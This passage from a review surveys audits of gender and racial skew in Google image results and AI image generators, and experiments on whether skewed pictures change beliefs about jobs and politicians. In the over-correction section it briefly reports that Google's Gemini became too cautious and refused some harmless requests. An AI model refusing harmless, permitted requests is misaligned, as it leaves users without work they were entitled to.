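|---|---|---|---|
| An even split of men and women | 50% | 29.2% | −20.8 points |
| Women's share of seats worldwide | 26.7% | 29.2% | +2.5 points |

Google's image results show far fewer women than parity would require, but a slightly higher share than parliaments have. The second gap is 2.5 points, small enough that the 56 countries in the sample might account for it.

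Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so the comparison for each chamber is more informative. Women's displayed share was significantly below their share of seats in 20 of the 84 chambers, significantly above it in 21, and not significantly different in 43. The US House of Representatives was among the 43, while the results for the US Senate showed 5.8 points too few women. The confidence interval for the Senate ran from nearly 12 points too few to almost none. With intervals that wide, a chamber could be off by several points and still show no significant difference. Google's results follow the make-up of parliaments loosely, with a correlation between displayed and actual shares of 0.38 for lower chambers and 0.57 for upper ones.

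The second audit tested whether the results were stable. In March 2024, 20 automated browsers in each of 11 locations searched for 20 chambers in 11 countries. These 4,400 searches returned 152,098 images, many of which must have been repeats because the browsers sent identical queries. Women made up 22.5 percent of the people shown for lower chambers and 27 percent for upper chambers. The results varied considerably from one browser to the next, but women remained a minority across locations.

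In the researchers' statistical model, a chamber with 10 percentage points more women had about 5 points more women in its pictures. If that holds generally, Google's image results would tend to understate the differences between parliaments, showing too few women where women hold many seats and too many where they hold few. The simple correlation between women's share of seats and their share of pictures across the 20 chambers was 0.33, which was not statistically significant. In both audits, the software counted everyone who appeared in the pictures, so the totals could include visitors, staff and former members.

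Rohrbach and colleagues predicted that women's displayed share would rise with their share of seats but not exceed it. The 21 chambers above the benchmark contradict the second part. The published paper calls the evidence mixed and concludes that Google "accurately reflects" women's presence in most chambers. An earlier version, *Finding the white male* (2024), contained the same counts of 20 and 21 but reported "consistent support of all expectations". Its abstract also said the audits showed how search engines misrepresent non-white politicians, although the audits measured only gender. The published wording fits the data much better. The experiments in the same paper, however, used pages with one woman for every nine men, which is far more skewed than the average audit result.

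### Image generators

Image generators often depart further from the workforce than Google's results did, though the comparison is rough because the audits cover different jobs and years. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) compared four generations of Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators that anyone can download and run, using 8,000 pictures of people in 20 jobs and five wordings of the prompt for each job. On average, women make up about half of US workers in the 20 jobs but were only 24 percent of the people in the pictures.

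The share of men was 77 percent in both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, rose to 81 percent in SDXL, and fell to 70 percent in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Compared with their share of the workforce, women were underrepresented by an average of 27, 28, 31 and 20 percentage points in the four models, respectively. (The abstract gives a range of 20 to 46 points, but the higher figure applies only to jobs that Gupta and Brown class as historically female.) The gap was much larger for some occupations. Women are 82 percent of US social workers, but only about 20 percent of those in SDXL's pictures and 55 percent in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium dates from 2024, and the researchers' computer could not run later versions.

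Even a workforce benchmark can be ambiguous. Gupta and Brown compared pictures of "a cleaner" with a workforce that is 46 percent women, a figure that combines janitors (29 percent) with maids and housekeepers (89 percent). The models showed 8 to 20 percent women, which is too few by any of these figures, but the size of the skew depends on which job "cleaner" refers to. Gupta and Brown also describe Stable Diffusion 3 Medium as worse on pilots, because 98 percent of the pilots it showed were men, up from 80 to 88 percent in the earlier models. But women are 9 percent of US pilots, so the newer model isn't clearly further from reality. It showed too few women, while the earlier models showed too many.

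Commercial generators vary widely in how often they depict men. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested 13 of them in July and August 2025 with the same 75 prompts, 25 each for jobs that are stereotypically male, stereotypically female or neither. The table gives the percentage of men for all 13 combined and for four of them individually.

| | Male-typed jobs | Neutral jobs | Female-typed jobs | All prompts |
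|---|---|---|---|---|
| US workforce | 81 | 50 | 17 | not reported |
| All 13 generators | 93 | 68 | 23 | 61 |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | 96 | 88 | 16 | 67 |
| Imagen 4 (Google) | 96 | 44 | 16 | 52 |
| Gen-4 (Runway) | 96 | 40 | 4 | 47 |
| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | 64 | 44 | 38 | 49 |

An overall share near 50 percent can hide extreme stereotyping. Gen-4 came within four points of an even split overall by showing almost only men in male-typed jobs and almost only women in female-typed ones. Nova Canvas received the best fairness score, which measures distance from parity in each group of jobs. Compared with the actual workforce, its share of men was 17 points too low in male-typed jobs and about 20 points too high in female-typed ones. Imagen 4 was closer to the workforce in female-typed jobs and about as close in male-typed ones, but it scored much worse.

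Contreras concludes that the generators amplify stereotypes in both directions, reporting that they showed fewer men in female-typed jobs than the workforce figures would predict. But the paper's own averages show more men in those jobs, with 23 percent in the images and 17 percent in the workforce. By those averages, the generators overrepresented men in all three groups of jobs, by about 12, 19 and 6 points, though the 6-point gap was not statistically significant. This looks more like a general excess of men than an exaggeration of every stereotype.

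The evaluation has other weaknesses. Each model's figure for a group of jobs comes from at most 25 images, so it could easily be off by 15 or 20 percentage points. Contreras used language models to look up the workforce figures, and he or she works for the company that sells the evaluation tool. However, a human rater agreed with the tool's labels on 135 of 140 images.

Balestrio tested newer commercial models with prompts that mention no job. In January 2026, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 each produced 1,600 pictures of "a person", "a human being", "an individual" or "someone". Women made up 94 percent of Google's pictures and 29 percent of OpenAI's. DeepFace classified about 96 percent of the people in both sets as white. Pooling the two sets would give 62 percent women and hide the difference between the models.

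Small changes in a prompt's wording can have large effects. GPT Image 1.5 showed men in 99 percent of its pictures of "a human being" but only 28 percent of its pictures of "someone". *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) found 82 percent men in images from the generator Midjourney when the prompt named a job and 66 percent when it described the work instead. In the Stable Diffusion comparison, results varied more between wordings in the newest model than in the oldest. The results of an audit that uses one prompt per job may therefore depend as much on the wording as on the model.

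An image generator can roughly match the real share of women in different jobs and still portray women and men differently. *The Digital Mirror* (Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala, 2025) compared pictures from spring 2024 with the Finnish workforce, sorting jobs into five bands by the share of women. The generator Ideogram produced a share within the right range in every band. However, about 75 percent of its women were smiling, compared with 33 percent of its men, and 19 percent of the women had wrinkles or grey hair, compared with 45 percent of the men. Ideogram thus reproduced the age gap that Guilbeault and colleagues found online.

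### Over-correction

Developers can also overcorrect for skewed results. In February 2024, users asked Google's Gemini chatbot for pictures of German soldiers in 1943, and some results showed Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Other users got similarly implausible pictures of popes and US founders. Within days, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

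A varied set of faces is a reasonable response to the prompt "a soldier", which could mean a soldier anywhere, but pictures of "a German soldier in 1943" can be checked against the historical record. Google had applied much the same correction to both. In late August 2024, the company began to allow pictures of people again, first for paying users, with a newer model called Imagen 3. It still blocked photorealistic pictures of identifiable people and all pictures of children.

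The later audits found different patterns in Google's models. Imagen 4 showed slightly more women than men in neutral jobs in 2025, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Image depicted nearly everyone as a young white woman in 2026. An audit records only outputs, so it can't establish whether Google removed its old correction, replaced it or trained the model on different pictures.

Two audits of OpenAI's DALL·E 3 found opposite gender biases. *The Digital Mirror* found men in 87 percent of its pictures of people at work, and women were a minority even in jobs where they hold over 90 percent of the posts. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) found that DALL·E favoured women, which it attributes to OpenAI adding words to users' prompts behind the scenes. Women made up 83 percent of DALL·E's astronauts, compared with 17 percent of all NASA astronauts since the agency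 began. The NASA figure includes the all-male groups of its first two decades, so it understates women's share of recent recruits. The two audits used different prompts and reached the model in different ways, one through ChatGPT and the other through OpenAI's interface for programmers, so the product's name alone doesn't identify what each audit tested.

Users can cause over-correction themselves by asking for diversity. Raza and colleagues gave five generators a plain prompt for each of five jobs, then added an instruction to show diverse people. Grok-2's chief executives and software engineers went from all men to all women. Imagen 4's chief executives went from all white to none white, and its software engineers from no women to 90 percent women. Each job and prompt had only ten pictures, so the exact percentages mean little, but a change from none to all is unlikely to be due to chance.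 The same instruction reduced the share of women among Imagen 4's nurses from 100 to 40 percent, which is closer to parity but further from the US workforce, where 87 percent of registered nurses are women.

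## Does a skewed page of image results change beliefs about who does which job?

In 2013 women made up 11 percent of the people in Google's top image results for "CEO", while they held 27 percent of chief executive jobs in the US. In a news release about the audit by Kay, Matuszek and Munson, Langston (2015) wrote that gaps like this "can change searchers' worldviews". To test that, researchers have to show people different pages of pictures and compare their beliefs afterwards.

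Four teams published experiments of this kind between 2015 and 2025. They asked about different beliefs: what percentage of a job's workers are women, whether a man or a woman is more likely to hold the job, which gender people associate with it, and how old its workers are.

### Eight pictures and a two-week wait

Kay and colleagues recruited US workers on Mechanical Turk who had a good record on the site. They first asked participants what percentage of the people in a job were women. To make their purpose less obvious, they also asked how much education the job usually required, whether it was growing and how prestigious it was. Participants could answer for as many jobs as they liked.

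Two weeks later, Kay and colleagues invited the same people back. Those who returned saw a page of eight pictures for each job they had answered questions about. The researchers had built these pages from Google's results, changing only the mix of men and women. Depending on which pictures were available, a page could show all men, all women, an even split, the proportions in the workforce or in Google's results, or either of those proportions reversed. Participants picked one picture for an imaginary business presentation and rated how well the page matched the search term. On the next screen, they answered the original four questions again.

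Their estimates moved slightly towards the pictures. With everything in percentage points, the regression was

later estimate = 7.4 + 0.070 × (displayed share) + 0.803 × (earlier estimate).

Suppose someone first estimates that women make up 30 percent of the people in a job. The equation predicts a later estimate of 33.2 percent if two of the eight pictures show women, and 36.7 percent if six do. A 50-point difference in the share of pictures showing women therefore changes the predicted estimate by 3.5 points.

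Both predictions are above 30, although the first page showed only 25 percent women. This is probably because people's answers vary from day to day, so a higher answer tends to follow an unusually low one. Kay and colleagues had no group that answered twice without seeing any pictures, so a simple before-and-after comparison is misleading. Comparing people who saw different pages avoids this problem.

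### What the "7 percent" measures

The 0.070 in the equation is the source of a figure that later papers often repeat. It is roughly the weight on the images, or *w*: how far a person's estimated share moves towards the displayed share, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). In symbols,

new estimate = (1 − *w*) × (old estimate) + *w* × (displayed share).

If *w* is 0.07, someone who believes a share is 30 percent and sees 80 percent in the results moves to 33.5 percent. Kay's equation gives the old estimate a weight of 0.80 instead of the formula's 0.93, but day-to-day variation in people's answers could explain the difference. Based on the standard error, the 95 percent confidence interval for *w* is about 0.02 to 0.12.

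*Fairness in Image Search* (2023) describes the result as a shift in users' perceptions "by 7%", which a reader could easily take to mean seven percentage points. The loose wording began with Kay and colleagues, who write in their introduction that the altered pages shifted estimates by about 7 percent on average. In their results section, they say more precisely that the page determined about 7 percent of a person's later opinion. By their equation, an estimate would differ by seven points only between a page of all women and a page of all men.

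Google's actual results in 2013 were much less extreme than that. For an evenly split job, where the pictures showed about 45 percent women, an accurate page would raise the average estimate by about a third of a percentage point. For chief executives, where the gap was 16 points, it would raise the estimate by about 1.1 points.

Participants' beliefs were also fairly accurate to begin with. The true percentages explained about 72 percent of the variation in their first estimates, so most people weren't relying on the pictures to learn who does which job.

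Kay and colleagues don't report how many people took part in the experiment, though the regression's degrees of freedom suggest a little over 200 pairs of answers. Choosing and rating pictures probably made participants look more closely than they would in an ordinary search, and they gave their estimates immediately afterwards. The researchers describe the effect as short-term. They cite cultivation theory as a reason to expect a larger effect from repeated exposure, but they didn't test this.

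### Whether viewers feel they belong

A woman considering engineering may know what percentage of engineers are women and still feel unwelcome after scrolling past rows of men. *An Image of Society* (Metaxa, Gan and colleagues, 2021) showed participants search results with different proportions of women and people of colour, then asked about their impressions of the occupation and whether they would feel they belonged in it.

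Viewers' responses depended on the gender and racial mix of the pictures and on their own gender and race. In Stanford HAI's *Danaë Metaxa* (2021), a profile of the lead researcher, Metaxa says that women and people of colour were more likely to feel alienated when people like them were underrepresented. An average over all viewers could hide such an effect. If a page of men made women feel less welcome and men more welcome by the same amount, the average would not change in a sample with equal numbers of women and men.

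People can feel they belong less in a job without lowering their estimate of how many women do it. Metaxa describes an earlier experiment in which the visual design of a computer science course page affected whether women felt they belonged in the class and could succeed there, though a page's design gives no figures about who takes the course. Skewed search results could similarly affect belonging by making a workplace seem unfriendly to someone who already knew how few women worked there.

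A particular woman's sense of whether she would feel at home among engineers is also harder to judge as an error than an estimate of 20 percent, because it can't be checked against labour statistics. The study's main contribution is to show that a page can affect viewers differently depending on whether it depicts people like them.

### Jobs that people know nothing about

Most people have met nurses and seen hundreds of pictures of them, so a few more pictures may not change their beliefs much. *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (Vlasceanu and Amodio, 2022) largely avoided this problem by using four obscure jobs: chandler (candle-maker), draper (cloth seller), peruker (wig-maker) and lapidary (gem-cutter).

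For Study 3, the researchers recruited 130 people in the US with an average age of 42. Participants first said whether a man or a woman was more likely to hold each job. They then saw a page of image results for it, showing either nine men for every woman or equal numbers of each. The researchers took these proportions from Google searches for the word "person" in different countries, not from real searches for wig-makers. The results for "person" were about 90 percent men in Hungary and Turkey and about half men in Iceland and Finland.

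After seeing each page, participants again said who was more likely to hold the job. They also said who was more likely to be hired, and each time chose between a male and a female applicant based on their pictures. Vlasceanu and Amodio give the two percentages in the second row of the table below; the others follow from their test statistics.

| Percentage choosing a woman | Nine men for every woman | Equal numbers |
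|---|---|---|
| More likely to hold the job, before the page | 36 | 39 |
| More likely to hold the job, after the page | 31 | 58 |
| More likely to be hired | 27 | 56 |
| Participant's own choice of applicant | 39 | 64 |

Most of the change in Study 3 came from the balanced page, which reversed participants' tendency to assume that these workers were men. The page with nine men for every woman did not significantly strengthen that assumption. The study is therefore better evidence that balanced pictures can weaken the assumption than that skewed pictures create it.

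Study 4 produced stronger evidence about skewed pages. Its 137 participants saw either nine men for every woman or seven women for every three men. The second ratio was roughly what Google returned for "person" in Belgium. This time the mostly male page made people about 11 percentage points less likely to name a woman, and the mostly female page made them about 32 points more likely. The pages also changed who participants expected to be hired. Study 5, with 128 people, replicated these results. Its participants chose the female applicant about 33 points more often after mostly female pages than after mostly male ones.

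It isn't clear why the mostly male page had a significant effect in Study 4 but not in Study 3. Vlasceanu and Amodio suggest a contrast effect. If participants saw both male-dominated and female-dominated pages, the men would stand out more than they would next to balanced pages. Seeing different mixes for different jobs could also have helped participants guess what the researchers were testing. People rarely see such a comparison in an ordinary search.

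These effects look far larger than those in Kay's experiment, partly because of the question. When people must choose between a man and a woman, a small change in belief can flip the answer. If everyone thought that 48 percent of perukers were women, and a page of results raised that estimate to 52 percent, everyone would switch from "a man" to "a woman". We can't tell from the answers how far the estimated share moved. The unfamiliar jobs also matter, because someone who has never heard of a peruker has little to go on except the page.

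Vlasceanu and Amodio argue that the pictures changed people's idea of a typical worker, which then influenced whom they hired. In their mediation analysis, which statistically divides an effect into different routes, about 66 percent of the effect on hiring went through that idea. But the researchers did not manipulate that idea separately. Someone who has just said that a peruker is probably a woman may pick the female applicant to be consistent, or because both answers reflect the same pictures. The hiring task was also very simple, since participants didn't have to weigh qualifications or live with the consequences. An employer filling a familiar job would have much more to consider.

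### Searching on Google itself

In their preregistered 2024 experiment, Guilbeault and colleagues had people search the web themselves. They recruited participants through the survey site Prolific to match the US population by sex, age and ethnicity, and 423 people completed the three main versions of the task in March 2022. Each person's task covered 22 jobs, drawn at random from a list of 54 in science, technology and the arts.

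One group used Google Images to find and upload a picture of each job. Another used Google News to find and upload a written description. A control group looked up unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. After each upload, participants rated which gender they most associated with a job, on a slider from −1 (female) to 1 (male). The main outcome was the rating's distance from 0, so equally strong associations with women and men counted the same.

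The pictures were much more gendered than the texts. Averaged across the jobs, the image group's uploads were 0.42 further from an even balance than the text group's. Part of this comes from the medium, since a writer can describe a doctor's work without mentioning the doctor's sex, while a photograph of a doctor usually shows it. Participants' stated associations differed far less, and were 0.06 stronger in the image group than in either the text group or the control group. That equals three percentage points if the slider is read as a scale of shares, but participants were asked for an association, not a percentage.

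Some jobs showed much larger differences. Guilbeault and colleagues give the example of "model", which the text group rated −0.32 on average and the image group rated −0.62. That gap of 0.30 is five times the average effect.

The text and control groups differed by only 0.001, which suggests that pictures strengthened people's associations while written descriptions did not change them. However, an additional test could rule out only differences of 0.11 or more between those two groups. The effect of pictures was 0.06, so the test could not rule out an equally large effect of written descriptions.

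The main test compared average ratings for 54 jobs, but the same people rated many of those jobs. If the image group happened to contain more people who push sliders to the ends, all 54 averages would shift together and a chance difference would look like a consistent pattern. The researchers had already found the same result in a nearly identical study, although that one had no control group. The repeated result makes chance a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out problems that both designs share, such as asking for a rating straight after each upload.

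Using the real Google made the task realistic but gave the researchers less control. They randomly assigned people to look for pictures or text, so the overall difference of 0.06 is good evidence of a causal effect. But they did not control the percentage of women on each page of results, and participants chose which picture to upload. Guilbeault and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.79 between the gender balance of the uploads for a job and people's average rating of it. That correlation would be strong even if the pictures had no influence, because both the pictures and people's existing beliefs reflect real differences between jobs, such as the fact that most nurses are women.

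### What lasted for three days

After the search task, participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words into categories. They pressed one of two keys to sort words such as "uncle", "daughter", "physics" and "poetry". A person gets a positive score if they sort faster when male words share a key with science words and female words share a key with liberal arts words.

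All groups had positive scores on average. The image group scored 0.11 higher than the control group, which was a statistically significant difference. Its 0.05 lead over the text group was not significant by the usual standard (*p* = 0.09). Psychologists disagree about how reliable the test is, and Guilbeault and colleagues found that its scores were less stable across their studies than people's stated associations. They call the implicit results suggestive and treat the stated associations as their main finding.

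When participants retook the implicit test three days later, only the image group still scored significantly higher than the control group. That does not establish a difference between pictures and text, because one group can reach the significance threshold and another miss it even when their scores are similar. Guilbeault was more confident in an interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business, calling the effect "not a flash in the pan".

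The paper reports a three-day follow-up only for the implicit test, not for the associations participants stated immediately after each upload. The claim that the effect lasted therefore depends on the measure the researchers consider weaker. That test also covered science and the liberal arts in general, so a lasting difference in scores wouldn't show whether people still associated a particular job, such as model, more strongly with women.

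### Age and the ideal person to hire

Google's image results also tend to show women as younger than men. In their 2025 paper, Guilbeault and colleagues tested whether this affects people's beliefs about workers' ages. They again recruited through Prolific, and 459 people completed the task in November 2023. Each participant again covered 22 of the same 54 jobs.

The image group uploaded a picture for each job, labelled the gender of the person in it, and then estimated the average age of people in that job. A control group searched for unrelated pictures before estimating ages for the same jobs. People who had uploaded a picture of a woman estimated an average age 5.46 years lower than people who had uploaded a picture of a man.

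The comparisons with the control group suggest a smaller gap, of 2.39 years. Estimates were 1.75 years below the control group's after a picture of a woman and 0.64 years above it after a picture of a man. Guilbeault and colleagues say the 5.46-year figure holds the job constant, but it may still include differences between jobs, because participants probably uploaded women more often for "fashion model" than for "chief executive officer", and fashion models really are younger.

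Even the smaller gap can't be attributed entirely to the pictures, because participants picked them. Someone who already thinks of dancers as young women may choose a picture of a young woman and then give a low age, without the picture having changed their belief. Kay and colleagues had already found that people follow stereotypes when they choose a picture for a presentation, tending to select someone of the sex that was more common in the job.

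Guilbeault and colleagues tried to account for existing beliefs by asking the control group which gender was more common in each job. After adjustments for the job and the person, control participants estimated ages 2.15 years lower for jobs they thought of as female than for jobs they thought of as male. In the image group, the corresponding gap between pictures of women and pictures of men was 0.84 years wider (95 percent confidence interval roughly 0.2 to 1.4 years). This 0.84-year difference is a better estimate of what the pictures added, but it still compares a belief in one group with a chosen picture in the other. A cleaner experiment would randomly assign each participant a picture of a man or a woman.

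The evidence on hiring is weaker still. According to the paper's abstract, searching for images amplified bias in hiring preferences as well as beliefs. But only the control group, whose members had looked up things like apples, gave an ideal age for a new employee. Across the 54 jobs, they preferred older recruits for jobs they associated with men (correlation 0.58). That correlation can't show how pictures of workers affect hiring preferences, because these participants hadn't searched for any. It could also partly reflect differences in how much experience the jobs require.

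The image group answered a different question, rating how willing they would be to hire the person in the picture they had uploaded. Vlasceanu and Amodio's studies are better evidence that pictures can affect hiring choices, because the researchers assigned the pages themselves, but they used obscure jobs and did not ask about age.

### How often people see such pages

In all these experiments, the researchers chose which jobs participants would see or search for. In everyday life, people may seldom look for pictures of a job. *Perceptions in Pixels*, a study of real image searches, found that less than 5 percent of the different queries people entered were open-ended searches for people, meaning searches for a kind of person, such as "doctor", rather than for someone by name. Because billions of people use search engines, even a small percentage amounts to many pages of results, but a typical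 user may see few of them.

The effect on that user would depend heavily on how long each shift in belief lasts. Suppose every page has a weight of 0.07, all the pages show the same percentage of women, and nothing else alters the person's belief. If each shift lasted until the next page, about ten pages would close half the gap between the person's original estimate and the displayed share. But if each shift faded completely before the next page, the person's estimate would be no closer to the displayed share after a hundred pages than after one. Kay and colleagues measured the effect of a single exposure immediately afterward, so their result is compatible with both possibilities.

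## Does it change beliefs about who holds political office?

Rohrbach and colleagues also tested whether skewed image results change beliefs about who sits in a legislature. They ran two experiments, in August and September 2023, with 1,388 participants in total. Their skewed pages had the same mix of people as the parliament page with nine men and one woman.

### One woman for every nine men

The August experiment had 304 participants in the US and 303 in the UK, recruited through Prolific. Participants used a slider to estimate the percentage of women in the House of Representatives or the House of Commons. They then saw a screenshot of a Google image search for that chamber and could not move on for 20 seconds. One version showed equal numbers of women and men, and the other showed one woman for every nine men. The people in the pictures came from search results for the Swiss and Australian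 parliaments, so participants were unlikely to recognise them. Two more images showed the empty chamber and its official flag. Afterwards, participants estimated the percentage again.

| Change in the estimated share of women (percentage points) | US | UK |
|---|---|---|
| After the balanced page | +3.2 | +3.9 |
| After the page with nine men for every woman | −7.8 | −7.7 |
| Difference between the two pages | 11.0 | 11.6 |

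About 8 of the 11 points came from the skewed page and the rest from the balanced one. This is a little surprising, because women held 29 percent of the seats in the US House and participants' first estimates were reasonably accurate. Someone who starts at 29 percent is 21 points away from the balanced page and 19 points away from the skewed one, so the two pages should have shifted estimates by similar amounts. In Vlasceanu and Amodio's first test with obscure jobs, most of the change came from the balanced page. Perhaps people who already had a rough idea of the House found a half-female one hard to believe, but neither experiment tested this.

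The balanced page showed far more women than either chamber has. Yet across the two countries, estimates of women's share were almost exactly right on average among people who saw that page, and about 11 points too low among those who saw the skewed one.

The displayed shares on the two pages were 40 points apart, so a difference of 11 points implies a weight on the images of about 0.28. That is four times the 0.07 in Kay's experiment on jobs. The larger weight fits the idea that pictures matter more for people one never meets, but the experiments differed in other ways too. Kay's participants gave their two estimates two weeks apart, among questions on other subjects. In August 2023, participants looked at a page labelled with the name of a chamber and then immediately answered a question about who sits in it, so many of them could have guessed the purpose of the experiment.

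People's first estimate may have anchored their second, so in September Rohrbach and colleagues asked 781 people in the US for estimates only after they saw the page. They also added two pages, one with few nonwhite politicians and one with few women and few nonwhite politicians. The table compares these estimates with those of people who saw a page balanced by both gender and race.

| Difference in the estimated share (percentage points) | Few women shown | Few nonwhite politicians shown | Few of either shown |
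|---|---|---|---|
| Women | −11.5 | −0.8 (not significant) | −9.5 |
| Nonwhite politicians | −1.8 (not significant) | −7.7 | −9.5 |
| Nonwhite women | −5.4 | −5.3 | −7.0 |

The article's text gives larger effects for nonwhite politicians, 10.6 and 12.5 points, but the supplement by Rohrbach and colleagues lists those numbers as bounds of the confidence intervals and gives the estimates as 7.7 and 9.5. People significantly underestimated the share of nonwhite women only after seeing the page that showed few of either group.

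A page with few nonwhite politicians lowered estimates for nonwhite politicians but barely changed those for women. If the skewed pages had simply made people more pessimistic about politics, both estimates should have fallen. The September result for women also almost exactly matches August's, so the anchor did not cause it.

Rohrbach's audits found that real pages are much less skewed than the ones in the experiments. In the abstract of the 2024 version, Rohrbach and colleagues nevertheless attributed distorted perceptions to "these biases", meaning the ones in the audits. In the published abstract, they attribute the distortion to "more extreme cases", which the experiments tested.

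### From a share of seats to a chance of winning

Rohrbach and colleagues propose that people who wrongly think few women hold office may conclude that women are less able to win elections, and may also feel that government is less responsive to people like themselves.

The first consequence relates to strategic discrimination, which Bateson defines in *Strategic Discrimination* (2020) as hesitating to support a candidate out of concern that other people will object to the candidate's identity. Abdul El-Sayed, who ran for governor of Michigan in 2018, recalled party insiders telling him that they weren't racist but that voters elsewhere in the state were, so he couldn't win.

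In May 2019, Bateson showed 1,947 US adults profiles of imaginary candidates for governor that differed only in race and gender. Participants rated white men "very electable" 37 percent of the time, Black men 35 percent, white women 32.5 percent and Black women 30.4 percent. The gap between white and Black men was not statistically significant. *Strategic Discrimination in the 2020 Democratic Primary* (Green, Schaffner and Luks, 2022) also found that, in a sample of nearly 3,000, likely Democratic primary voters saw women and candidates of colour as less electable.

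These ratings could reflect participants' own prejudice as well as the prejudice they expected from others. But on average, they thought 47 percent of other Americans would not vote for a woman for president, far more than surveys have recorded.

If Rohrbach and colleagues are right, image results could add to pessimism about women's chances of winning without making anyone more hostile to women. Even someone who knew exactly how few seats women hold would be wrong to infer that women who run have poor chances. Bateson points out that women who run for office in the US win as often as men. Much of the gap in seats may arise earlier, when people decide whether to run and whom to back.

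Bateson's work also gives a reason to doubt that correcting a number would help. In a later experiment, telling people how few Americans were actually biased against women and Black candidates had no effect on perceived electability. Good Authority's *Joe Biden isn't the only electable candidate*, Bateson's own account of the experiment, describes a sample of 2,219 people who had not voted for Donald Trump and did not want him re-elected. Telling participants that high Black turnout was the key to a Democratic victory did help, and a story about a Black woman who won in a mostly white, Trump-leaning district had a similar but smaller effect. However, the experiment corrected beliefs about prejudice, and beliefs about who holds office might work differently.

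The second consequence concerns external efficacy, a person's belief that government responds to people like them. Rohrbach and colleagues measured it by asking participants to rate, on a five-point scale, how much they agreed that officials care what people like them think and that people like them have a say.

### Testing the chain

Rohrbach and colleagues tested both consequences with mediation analysis, which splits the effect of the page into two parts:

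total effect = direct effect + (*a* × *b*).

*a* is the effect of the page on the estimated share, and *b* is the change in the outcome associated with each extra point of that estimate. Their product, *a* × *b*, is the indirect effect, the part of the page's effect on the outcome that supposedly comes from changing the estimate. In August, the skewed page lowered estimates by 11.1 points, and each extra point was associated with a score about 0.017 higher on the efficacy scale, so the indirect effect on efficacy is about −0.19.

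*a* is good evidence of cause and effect because the researchers assigned the pages at random. They did not do the same with the estimates, so *b* is a correlation. Treating *b* as a causal effect means assuming that the estimate shaped the outcome, not the reverse, and that nothing affects both except the few variables in the model, such as age, gender and party.

Suppose the estimated share has no influence on efficacy, but people who are optimistic about politics tend both to give higher estimates and to feel heard. Then *b* is positive, and the analysis will show a spurious negative indirect effect. If the page changed nobody's efficacy, the analysis will also show a spurious positive direct effect of the same size, because the two effects must add up to zero.

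The August results for efficacy look a lot like that. The supplement gives the direct and indirect effects but no significance test for their sums.

| Experiment and group shown less often | Outcome (scale) | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August, women | Electability of women (−5 to 5) | −0.07 | −0.17 | −0.24 |
| August, women | External efficacy (1 to 5) | +0.25 | −0.19 | +0.06 |
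| September, women | Ease of re-election for a woman (1 to 5) | +0.03 | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| September, women | External efficacy (1 to 5) | −0.01 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| September, nonwhite politicians | Ease of re-election for a nonwhite member (1 to 5) | −0.06 | −0.11 | −0.17 |
| September, nonwhite politicians | External efficacy (1 to 5) | +0.15 | −0.04 | +0.11 |

The article bases its conclusions on the six indirect effects, all of which are statistically significant. For efficacy, however, the sum of the direct and indirect effects is slightly positive in two of the three rows. People who saw the skewed page in August did not feel less heard than people who saw the balanced one. The page may have had two real effects that cancelled out, but it is hard to say why a page of men would make people feel more heard, apart from any effect on their estimates.

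The evidence for an effect on electability is stronger. All three sums are negative, and most or all of each comes through the estimate, but they are small. The August page shifted opinion by about a quarter of a point on an 11-point scale. In September, participants also sorted eight names, presented as candidates in their preferred party's primary, by their chances of winning. The indirect effect on the women's ratings was −0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1.

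Rohrbach and colleagues could have strengthened the August analysis by including what each participant believed before seeing the page, which they had already recorded. Their mediation model leaves this out, so *b* still partly reflects lasting differences between people who guess high and people who guess low.

### What the article left out

The preregistered plan for August included a simpler test of whether the skewed page lowered women's perceived chances and participants' efficacy overall. The researchers moved this test to the supplement "to avoid confusion between direct and indirect pathways". The supplement's text describes significant falls in both countries, but its tables don't support that.

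The measure of perceived chances was the average of the electability question and two others, on women's qualifications and their likelihood of winning. It changed by +0.03 in the US (*p* = 0.79) and −0.19 in the UK (*p* = 0.10), neither of which was significant. Efficacy rose by a non-significant 0.12 in the US. The UK figures for efficacy don't line up with their column headings, and could be read as a fall of 0.42 or a non-significant rise of 0.10. The rise is more plausible, because a fall of 0.42 would not fit the two countries' combined figure of +0.06.

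The article also omits two preregistered outcomes that came out null. The skewed page did not detectably make people value stereotypically masculine traits more in a leader or feminine traits less, or change how important they considered stereotypically masculine or feminine political issues. The researchers say that these outcomes were outside the article's main interest and that the trait scales were unreliable. But the outcomes bear on the abstract's claim that skewed results "actively reinforce a white and masculinized view of politics". Although the pages changed how many women people thought were in the legislature, they did not detectably change what people wanted a politician to be like.

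Other departures matter less. The September plan had no hypothesis about efficacy, and Rohrbach and colleagues had to give up a population-based sample because they were short of funding. They also added search engine use as a control variable in August, but the shift in estimates is practically the same without it.

### Who feels heard

Survey research outside these experiments also supports the link between estimated share and efficacy. Stauffer (2021), in *Public Perceptions of Women’s Inclusion and Feelings of Political Efficacy*, found in national US surveys that both men and women who thought more women sat in Congress felt that government was more responsive. Clark and Rogers (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Minority Inclusion and Feelings of Political Efficacy*, repeated the analysis with a separate survey. In both studies, people who believed women held 35 percent of seats scored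 about 0.03 higher on a 0-to-1 efficacy scale than people who believed women held 25 percent, a difference of roughly an eighth of a standard deviation. Clark and Rogers found a similar link for Black legislators.

On the same 0-to-1 scale, *b* in Rohrbach's experiments is between 0.02 and 0.04 for every ten points, so the results agree quite well. But they are all correlations, and an optimistic view of politics could produce all of them.

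Stauffer ruled out the possibility that question order created the link. Asking people for a percentage first might make them think about women's representation when they answer the next question. Stauffer recruited 1,600 people on Mechanical Turk and asked half of them about efficacy first, with several minutes of other material in between. The link was about as strong in either order.

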